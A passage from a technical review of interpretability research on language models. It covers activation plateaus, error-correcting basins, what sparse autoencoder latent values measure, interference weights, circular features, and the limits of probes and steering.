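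The contrastive result held in five other models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. It also held for disturbances at layers 5, 10 and 20, for other measures of the response, and for activations from Chinese text and computer code. The mean p was between 2.24 and 2.63 in all these tests. When the researchers gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

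### Checking the method on known features

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the method detects error correction where it exists by applying it to a small network with known features. The network removes random noise from inputs in which exactly two features are active. It has 1,024 neurons for 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features, and each neuron applies tanh³. Near zero, this function is almost exactly the cube of its input, so an input of 0.1 becomes about 0.001.

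Along the true feature directions, p was between 3 and 3.4, and highest in the network with the most features per neuron. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 for test directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones, and to 2 for random directions. The researchers conclude that the values of p in language models are probably lower bounds, since contrastive directions are imperfect estimates of the true features.

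The fit is also likely to underestimate p because it assumes that only the two directions under test contribute to the response. Suppose the true p is 3 and a model has 100,000 equally sensitive features along random directions in 4,096 dimensions. For a disturbance of length 1 along one feature, that feature contributes 1 to the sum, and all the others together contribute about 0.6. This background is nearly the same for every direction, so it reduces the relative difference between single directions and mixtures. To produce the same response as a disturbance along a single feature, an equal mixture would have to be 7% larger instead of 12%, and the fit would give a p of about 2.5.

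The toy network shows that the method can detect error correction, but it can't show that language models use the same mechanism, because its function suppresses small inputs by design. Its random weights were also fixed in advance, and only two overall scales could be adjusted. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attach little importance to the exact values.

A p above 2 doesn't require superposition, because features at right angles, each with its own threshold, would also produce it. The test therefore gives direct evidence about whether the model treats certain directions as special, but only indirect evidence about whether it has more features than dimensions.

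### Error-correcting basins

Heimersheim is an author of all the perturbation papers discussed so far, so evidence from another group is useful. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues studied Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026). They moved an activation around a circle centred on the origin, keeping the activation's length constant, and recorded what one or more layers did to each point.

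The researchers first measured how much the layers lengthened the vector. Real activations usually grew moderately. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance grew less at many layers, and often shrank. At the best layer of each model, growth alone separated real activations from random vectors with an AUROC between 0.965 and 0.997, although it was much less informative at some other layers. When the researchers inserted random vectors into a model, the vectors' growth gradually approached that of real activations over the following layers.

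Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction that moves unnatural activations into natural regions. The evidence is indirect because two vectors can grow at the same rate without having similar content. A random vector also has no correct value for the model to restore. The result is therefore closer to a general pull towards familiar activations than to removing interference from a particular feature.

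The second measurement was how fast the output moved as the input moved around the circle. Where the output moves slowly, the layers draw nearby activations together, and Finlayson and colleagues call these regions basins. On a circle through two real activations, each activation had its own basin, and a barrier of fast movement separated the two. Pairs of random vectors generally shared one basin. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from random ones with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996. A single layer showed no clear difference in speed between real and random activations, so the barriers build up over several layers, as the plateau boundaries did in GPT-2 Large.

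Some basins correspond to recognizable properties. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from ordinary answers fell into different basins along the direction associated with refusal. Moving the activation of only the first response token into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

In Llama 3.1 8B, English, Chinese and Greek text had separate basins. Finlayson and colleagues used this finding to make the model switch from English to Chinese. The usual method adds a vector of fixed strength to every activation. They instead chose the strength separately for each token, so that the activation landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. On text from a different source than the text used to tune the fixed strength, their method reduced the share of non-Chinese tokens from 8.2% to 6.6% and raised the share of Chinese tokens from 74.8%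 to 77.9%. The improvement is modest, but it shows that the location of a basin helps to predict the model's output. Finlayson and colleagues describe their work as largely exploratory.

For a graded feature, a basin would make the raw projection a poor guide to what later layers use. Two activations with different projections onto the "Chinese" direction could become nearly the same a few layers later if both started in the same basin, and two with almost equal projections could end up far apart if a barrier lay between them.

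### Rival explanations

Plateaus might have nothing to do with superposition. Training could make a network robust to small changes in general, as it does to small variations in its input. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept this possibility but reply that their main result doesn't depend on what causes the plateaus. Robustness that was the same in every direction would give p = 2 everywhere, but the candidate features consistently had higher values of p than the controls. This reply is convincing against that form of robustness, but less so against robustness that depends on which changes are common in text, because a model could learn to respond to those changes without storing more features than it has dimensions.

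Real activations may instead lie near a curved surface (a "data manifold") with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, and later layers may push stray activations back towards it. This would explain why random vectors and arbitrary combinations of SAE latents have smaller plateaus, and why random vectors come to behave like real ones as they pass through a model. It could also produce a p above 2 if a contrastive direction leads along the surface to other natural activations while a mixture leads away from it, because the layers would then counteract the mixture more strongly.

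One observation counts somewhat against this last step. The directions for wealth and gender had a p of 2.40, yet when the researchers pushed Gemma-2-9B towards both "poor" and "female", it continued a neutral prompt with a story about a homeless woman. The mixture therefore produced a meaningful, ordinary combination of properties, but the model still responded to it less readily than to either direction alone. One example can't show whether the same is true of the other 317 pairs.

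The manifold explanation is one of a group of explanations in which networks correct errors but features aren't fixed directions. A property might correspond to one direction near some activations and another elsewhere. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim concede that such explanations are broadly consistent with their observations. However, the contrastive directions gave a p above 2 for activations from English, Chinese and computer code, which suggests that they keep some of their special status across different kinds of text. p is fitted to the median response over 30 activations, though, so it could hide considerable variation between activations.

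In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that searching for the directions with the highest p returns directions that don't otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that a p above 2 is necessary for a direction to be a feature but not sufficient.

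## Which number is a feature's value: evidence from learned dictionaries

Even if a model responds to a direction as if it were a feature, we still need a number for how much of the feature is present on a given input. Researchers usually take this number from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and call it the feature's activation, but they also use "activation" for at least three other quantities.

### Four numbers with one name

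Suppose a feature has a true value of 0.4 and interference adds 0.1, so its raw projection is 0.5. Two ReLU neurons take this projection as input, one with a threshold of 0.2 and the other with a threshold of 0.6. The first outputs 0.3 and the second outputs 0. If an SAE trained on the same activations has its own threshold of 0.4 and leaves larger values unchanged, it outputs 0.5.

| Quantity | Neuron with threshold 0.2 | Neuron with threshold 0.6 |
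|---|---|---|
| Raw projection | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value from the SAE | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effective activation | 0.3 | 0 |
| Effect of lowering the projection to 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Effect of raising the projection to 1 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

None of these numbers equals the true value, 0.4. The last two rows show the fourth meaning, the size of the effect of changing the feature. A researcher who deleted the feature would conclude that the second neuron does not respond to it, while one who amplified it would conclude that the neuron responds strongly.

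*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents can do research with SAEs, distinguishes measuring a latent from intervening on it. The value an SAE assigns to a latent measures how strongly the latent is expressed in a text. To measure the latent's causal effect, a researcher adds a multiple of its direction to the activation vector and compares the model's outputs. This is called steering, and the multiple is the steering strength.

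### An SAE encoder as a filter

An SAE has an encoder, which assigns a value to each latent, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector from those values:

f = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Like a neuron with a bias, each row of the encoder takes a projection of the activations, adds a constant and applies a ReLU. The SAE therefore also reads the activations, but it is not part of the model. A latent's encoder and decoder directions can also differ, so the encoder's projection need not equal the raw projection onto the decoder direction.

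Early SAEs learned by minimizing the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latents' values, called an L1 penalty. The penalty keeps most values at zero, but it also reduces the others. With a single feature of value v and a decoder direction of length 1, the loss is

(v − f)² + λf

which is smallest at f = v − λ/2, or at 0 if v is below λ/2. With v = 1 and λ = 1, the SAE outputs ½ although it could have reconstructed the activation perfectly. This is soft thresholding, and it occurs even without any interference to remove.

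The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that the penalty shrinks the values even when the SAE has the right set of active latents. It also notes that values from different SAEs may not be comparable. Doubling a decoder direction and halving its value leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so adding one unit of a latent can be a different intervention in each SAE unless the directions have the same length.

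Interference makes the problem worse. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) gives a toy example in which the projection onto a feature's direction is normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the feature is absent, and mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 when it is present. A ReLU with a threshold of 0 fires on half of the inputs without the feature. Raising the threshold to 1 cuts this to 16% and misses only 2% of the inputs with the feature. But a typical signal of 2 then comes out as 1, because the ReLU measures a latent's size from the same threshold that determines whether the latent is active.

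### Separating detection from size

The Gated SAE uses two numbers instead. A gate compares the projection with a threshold and outputs 0 or 1, and a separate ReLU estimates the size. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate. Gradient descent cannot train a hard threshold directly, so training applies the penalty to the positive part of the gate's input and also requires a copy of the decoder to reconstruct the activation from that positive part.

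Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with ordinary SAEs in several models. The table shows results for the attention output at layer 20 of Gemma-7B. To measure "loss recovered", they replaced the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction. At 100%, the model predicts text as well as it did before the replacement, and at 0%, it predicts as badly as it does when the activation is set to zero. Relative size is 1 if the reconstructions need no rescaling and less than 1 if they are too small.

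| SAE | Active latents per token | Loss recovered | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 18.7 | 78.4% | 0.76 |
| Gated | 18.7 | 86.6% | 1.02 |
| ReLU | 32.6 | 86.0% | 0.80 |
| Gated | 14.8 | 85.9% | 1.00 |

The Gated SAE needed fewer than half as many active latents as the ReLU SAE for the same loss recovered, even though the ReLU SAE had 50% more latents in total. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also froze the directions of an ordinary SAE trained on a one-layer model and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the Gated SAE, so the L1 penalty had apparently led to worse directions too. Rescaling an old SAE's values therefore corrects their average size but does not make them equal to the values a better SAE would give.

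If the gate and the size estimate share a direction, a Gated SAE is equivalent to a single encoder with a JumpReLU, which applies hard thresholding: it outputs 0 below a threshold θ and leaves larger values unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained such SAEs directly. They replaced the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for each active latent regardless of its value, so large values are no longer penalized more than small ones.

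Training adjusts the threshold θ by estimating how a small change in θ would affect the average loss over many inputs. The estimate comes from inputs whose projections lie close to θ. If including borderline values reduces reconstruction error by less than λ, the threshold rises. For a single feature without interference, leaving out a value v adds v² to the loss and including it adds λ, so the best threshold is √λ. The threshold of 0.4 in the opening example would correspond to λ = 0.16.

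Researchers choose λ to get the sparsity they want, so the SAE's threshold may not match any neuron's. With a threshold of 0.4, the SAE outputs 0.5 for a signal that one of the two neurons doesn't respond to, and with a threshold of 0.6, it would output 0 for a signal that the other neuron does respond to.

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated SAEs with the same number of active latents, and at least as accurately as TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest values on each input. Human raters found the latents of all three types about equally interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called their JumpReLU method a "mild improvement" over existing ones.

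Under the TopK rule, a latent's value also depends on the other latents' projections. With k = 2, a projection of 0.5 is kept when the other two are 0.9 and 0.3, but set to 0 when they are 0.9 and 0.7.

### Perfect reconstruction with different values

Better reconstruction might seem to bring the values closer to the true ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that this can fail even for the simplest possible signal. Suppose the activation is always a multiple a of one direction v. An SAE could represent a positive a with one latent along v, whose value is a. It could also use two latents whose directions lie at an angle θ on either side of v. Their sideways parts cancel, and the reconstruction is again perfect if each has the value

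a / (2 cos θ)

At an angle of 60°, each latent has the value a. At about 84°, each has the value 5a. At 84°, removing one latent causes 25 times as much squared error as removing both, because nothing cancels the sideways part of the one that remains. So a latent's value and the effect of deleting it can both be poor measures of the size of the underlying signal.

Infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct this signal perfectly, and two of them can use latents that are almost at right angles to each other. An L1 or L0 penalty would favour the single latent along v, but TopK training does not penalise a second latent if k allows it. The example therefore applies less to Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, which are trained with such penalties. But penalties do not always remove the ambiguity. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* notes that correlated inputs and alternative sets of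 directions can leave the dictionary ambiguous even after a better encoder has reduced the shrinkage.

When several latents are active, overlaps affect the encoder and the decoder differently. An overlap between two decoder directions can improve the reconstruction if the latents tend to occur together, while cross-talk in the encoder changes the value assigned to one latent when another is present. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) finds that letting the encoder and decoder use different directions separates these two effects in TopK, JumpReLU and two other types of SAE. Using different directions also shifts pairs of latents that are active together towards overlaps that help reconstruction. The decoder directions alone therefore do not show how much interference an SAE's values contain.

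### Are weak activations less specific?

If a threshold lets through some interference, weak activations should include more false positives than strong ones. Suppose a feature is present with value 1 on 1% of inputs, and the interference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25. The probability that the feature is present then rises steeply with the projection.

| Projection | Probability that the feature is present |
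|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.75 | 36% |
| 1.0 | 97% |

A projection halfway between the values expected when a feature is absent and when it is present is no evidence either way, so the probability that the feature is present stays at the base rate. The Gated SAE paper describes the same pattern as a common problem, with a latent's strongest activations concerning one concept while those near zero are very noisy.

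Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measured how specific a latent's activations are at different strengths. They trained TopK SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, and divided each latent's activations into ten equal groups by strength. An evaluator saw five short texts and had to pick the intruder, the one that did not activate the latent. The other four activated it with similar strength. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

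The two researchers did the task themselves for 56 latents and were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. With a language model as the evaluator, accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest group than for the weakest. Accuracy was still well above chance for the weakest activations, and for the most interpretable latents it stayed above 75% in the weaker groups. Weak activations are therefore less specific on average, but they are not just noise. The SAEs kept only 32 latents per token, so the encoder had removed most of the small projections before the test. The raw projections could be much less specific.

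A second version of the task tested whether a latent's activation strength carries information beyond whether the latent is active. All five texts activated the latent, but the intruder came from a different strength group than the other four. If most latents were simple on/off detectors for one concept, strength would carry no further information and accuracy would be close to the 20% expected from guessing. If they measured degrees of something, the intruder should be easy to identify when the two groups were far apart in strength, whether it came from the stronger or the weaker group.

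The results fit neither prediction. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak intruder among very strong examples 51% of the time, but it found a strong intruder among weak examples only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The evaluator may be picking the text that least fits the common theme, and among weak, mixed examples, the strong one may look like the best fit. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents are not clean on/off detectors. They think some latents probably do measure a degree, but they found no clear evidence of it.

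*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which proposes using SAEs to measure concepts in text for statistical research, leaves out the size of activations by default because it is not yet well understood. It does find the size useful for generating descriptions of latents. *From What to How* (2025) reports that in CLIP, a model that relates images to text, latents with higher peak activations tend to be more interpretable. This compares different latents, so it does not show that a given latent becomes more specific as its activation rises.

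An SAE value of zero is also ambiguous. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studied latents that are active on a general prompt but not on a more specific version of it. Automatic explanations predicted these latents' activations somewhat less well than those of latents that remained active. According to the paper, the model doesn't necessarily discard the information when a latent becomes inactive. The projection may have fallen just below the SAE's threshold but still be above a neuron's.

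### Interference weights

Knowing the correct features and their values would not be enough to understand how a network computes with them. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies the connections between features. If one component writes a feature along one direction and a later component reads another feature along a second direction, the dot product of the two directions gives the strength of the connection, called a virtual weight. Since directions in superposition overlap, many virtual weights are nonzero even if the two features have no role in each other's computation, and these are called interference weights.

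The three directions in a plane from the background section are a small example. The network should copy each feature to its own output, so the ideal weights are 1 from each feature to itself and 0 between different features. The virtual weights are instead 1 and −0.5. The −0.5 causes no error when only one feature is present, but it halves both outputs when two are present with the value 1. All the features in this network are correct, but a diagram of its weights would show six inhibitory connections that the task does not need.

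Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between the actual weights and the ideal weights the network would have without superposition. The second sets each virtual weight to zero in turn and measures the change in the loss. A weight is real if the loss rises and interference otherwise. In the example, deleting a weight of −0.5 lowers the loss on inputs with both features and leaves it unchanged on the others, so both definitions classify the weight as interference.

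The first experiment used the autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition* with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Real weights were large, positive, and similar in two networks trained from different random starts, while interference weights in the two networks were unrelated. Size alone would have separated the two kinds fairly well.

Discarding small weights no longer worked when the features had to interact. A second network had to compute ReLU(Ax − 0.1) for 128 features in 16 dimensions, where A was a sparse random matrix of connections between features. Many interference weights were as large as real ones, so discarding the small ones would remove some real connections and keep many false ones. Anthropic researchers had seen a similar overlap in an earlier study of a one-layer language model, for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as text.

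Measuring every weight's effect on the loss takes too much computation in a large model, because ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections between two layers. Olah and colleagues tried estimates that need less, such as a weight's average contribution when the source feature is active, or a version that counts contributions to strongly active targets more heavily. These estimates were only moderately good at finding every real weight, but better at finding the ones that mattered most to the loss. They describe the work as very preliminary and ask readers to have little confidence in its claims.

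Interference weights mislead circuit analysis because a large weight can connect two features that are never active together, or contribute too little to push the target feature past its threshold. A follow-up note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, reports that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because their source and target features were never active together. For weights in a small transformer, the note measures how much each one affects the function the model computes and whether deleting it raises or lowers the loss.

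Researchers can avoid most of these false connections by studying a single prompt. Anthropic's attribution graphs trace the influence of the features active on that prompt. They use a substitute for the model's MLP blocks that reproduces the model's original output in about half of cases. However, a graph for one prompt does not describe the model in general.

Another approach weights each connection by how often its two features are active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that the corrected connections can differ greatly from the original weights, and that they depend on the texts used to count the co-activations as well as on the weights.

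Deleting weights one at a time also misses interactions between them. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) instead learned a ranking of the weights in the toy network and deleted all but the highest-ranked ones together. The reduced network had a lower loss than the full one, which is direct evidence that some of the deleted weights were harmful. Reading a single latent's role from the weights has the same problem. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) argues that the texts that activate a latent do not establish its role on their own, and supplements its analysis of weights with interventions.

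### The case for a single thresholded number

If every component that reads a feature has a threshold of at least 0.2, projections of 0.05 and 0.15 both have no effect on the rest of the network. Recording the difference between them would describe the activation vector in more detail but would not help explain what the network does. A good description would then give each feature a value of zero below the threshold and a graded value above it, as a JumpReLU SAE does. Activation plateaus also suggest that networks suppress many small disturbances.

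Reconstruction experiments partly support this view. In the residual stream of Gemma-7B at layer 20, a Gated SAE described each activation with about 67 active latents out of 131,072. When Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues replaced the real vector with the reconstruction, the model's loss rose from 2.54 to 2.66. Replacing it with zeros raised the loss to 19.6. On the paper's measure, the reconstruction scores 99.3%, but this sounds better than it is because the baseline is the zeroed model, which is useless. A rise of 0.12 is a noticeable loss of quality, so the reconstruction leaves out something the model uses.

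There is also some evidence that the assigned values correspond to effects. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited camera images so that a driving system should brake, and recorded how each SAE latent responded. It then amplified the latents directly, and those that had risen after the edit tended to increase braking. This supports using one number for both a feature's value and its effect. However, the comparison covered only the most responsive latents, and a match in direction does not show that doubling the value doubles the effect.

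### The case against a single number

The argument above assumes that the neurons that read a feature have similar thresholds. For the two neurons with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6, a value between those numbers is beneath only the higher threshold. Thresholds can differ because neurons can have different biases, and layer normalization makes the equivalent threshold vary from input to input.

If related words support each other's readings, as in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, part of a feature's value comes from the other active features. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, makes the stronger claim that networks also store how features combine, so that "surprise" with "birthday" means something different from "surprise" with "diagnosis". He added terms to an SAE for a three-billion-parameter model, some linear in the latents' values and some based on products of two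 values. Training the SAE and these terms together reduced the reconstruction error by 41%.

Most of that gain does not support the claim, because only the products depend on combinations. When Claflin used the reconstructions in the model, the linear terms alone reduced the error in the model's predictions by 50.9%, the products alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. Adding the products to the linear terms therefore improved the reduction by only about one percentage point. He also showed that changing one learned combination affected formal and emotional words in a way that separate effects could not explain. But he had selected that combination from 7,500 candidates because it responded strongly to such text, and the result was only moderately significant (p = 0.027).

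The best evidence against a single number comes from features with more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are independent or never occur together. A feature combining latitude and longitude would be reducible if the two varied independently, and so would one combining dog breeds, since only one breed applies at a time. To find irreducible features, they grouped SAE latents with similar directions and looked at the part of the activation each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year each formed a circle in the correct order.

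On an evenly spaced circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are about 51° apart, so the projection onto the "Monday" direction is 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. A projection of 0.62 could mean either of these days or a weaker version of Monday, and no threshold can distinguish them. But a threshold of 0.7 would detect Monday well, and seven such detectors could identify every day. An SAE can therefore describe the circle with separate scalars, which is how Engels and colleagues found it.

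But the detectors would not show the order of the days, which matters for questions such as which day comes three days after Monday. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that the models use them to answer such questions. For these features, position on the circle describes the value better than any one projection does. However, a few calendar circles do not show that most features work this way.

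### Probes and steering

If a feature's value is a single number, one SAE latent should often be enough to detect the feature, with a threshold that separates signal from interference. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports mixed evidence. The best latent for telling whether a historical figure was male responded to references to women, which makes sense, but some of the best latents for other tasks seemed unrelated to those tasks. A latent can therefore classify a dataset well without representing the concept the researcher was probing for.

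If a feature's value depends on which part of the network reads it, probes are weaker evidence, because a probe can find a value that no part of the network uses, as in the AND layers of Hänni and colleagues. Shi and colleagues rank successful probes near the bottom of their scale of evidence and require an intervention for claims about what the network computes. They also cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A researcher can find what a particular neuron receives by applying that neuron's own weights, normalization and threshold. A probe for a circular feature needs at least two projections.

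Thresholds imply that the effect of steering will not be proportional to its strength. If the projection starts at 0, adding 0.5 produces an output of 0.3 in the neuron with a threshold of 0.2 and nothing in the other. Adding 1 produces 0.8 and 0.4. Testing a single strength could therefore miss an effect entirely. The response also depends on how much of the feature was already present.

Large steering strengths also increase interference along with the signal. Suppose the steering direction overlaps with another feature's direction by 0.1. At a natural value of 1, it adds 0.1 to the other feature's projection, which both neurons' thresholds would remove. At a steering strength of 10, it adds 1, which would pass both. Steering can therefore switch on features that normal text would leave off. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) recounts earlier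 work in which steering improved a model's safety behaviour but weakened unrelated abilities, and this interference is one plausible reason for such side effects.

If overlap matters in this way, the arrangement of the decoder directions should help predict how a latent responds to steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found such a relationship, with correlations of magnitude about 0.4 in some settings. Knowing how often latents were active together added little to the prediction, though the paper measured this on a small set of texts and describes the measure as unreliable.

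A circular feature needs a different intervention. With the days evenly spaced on the circle, adding an equal amount of "Thursday" to an activation that represents Monday gives a vector that points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday and has less than half the original length. Changing the day to Thursday requires either removing the Monday component as well as adding Thursday, or rotating the activation within the plane of the circle.
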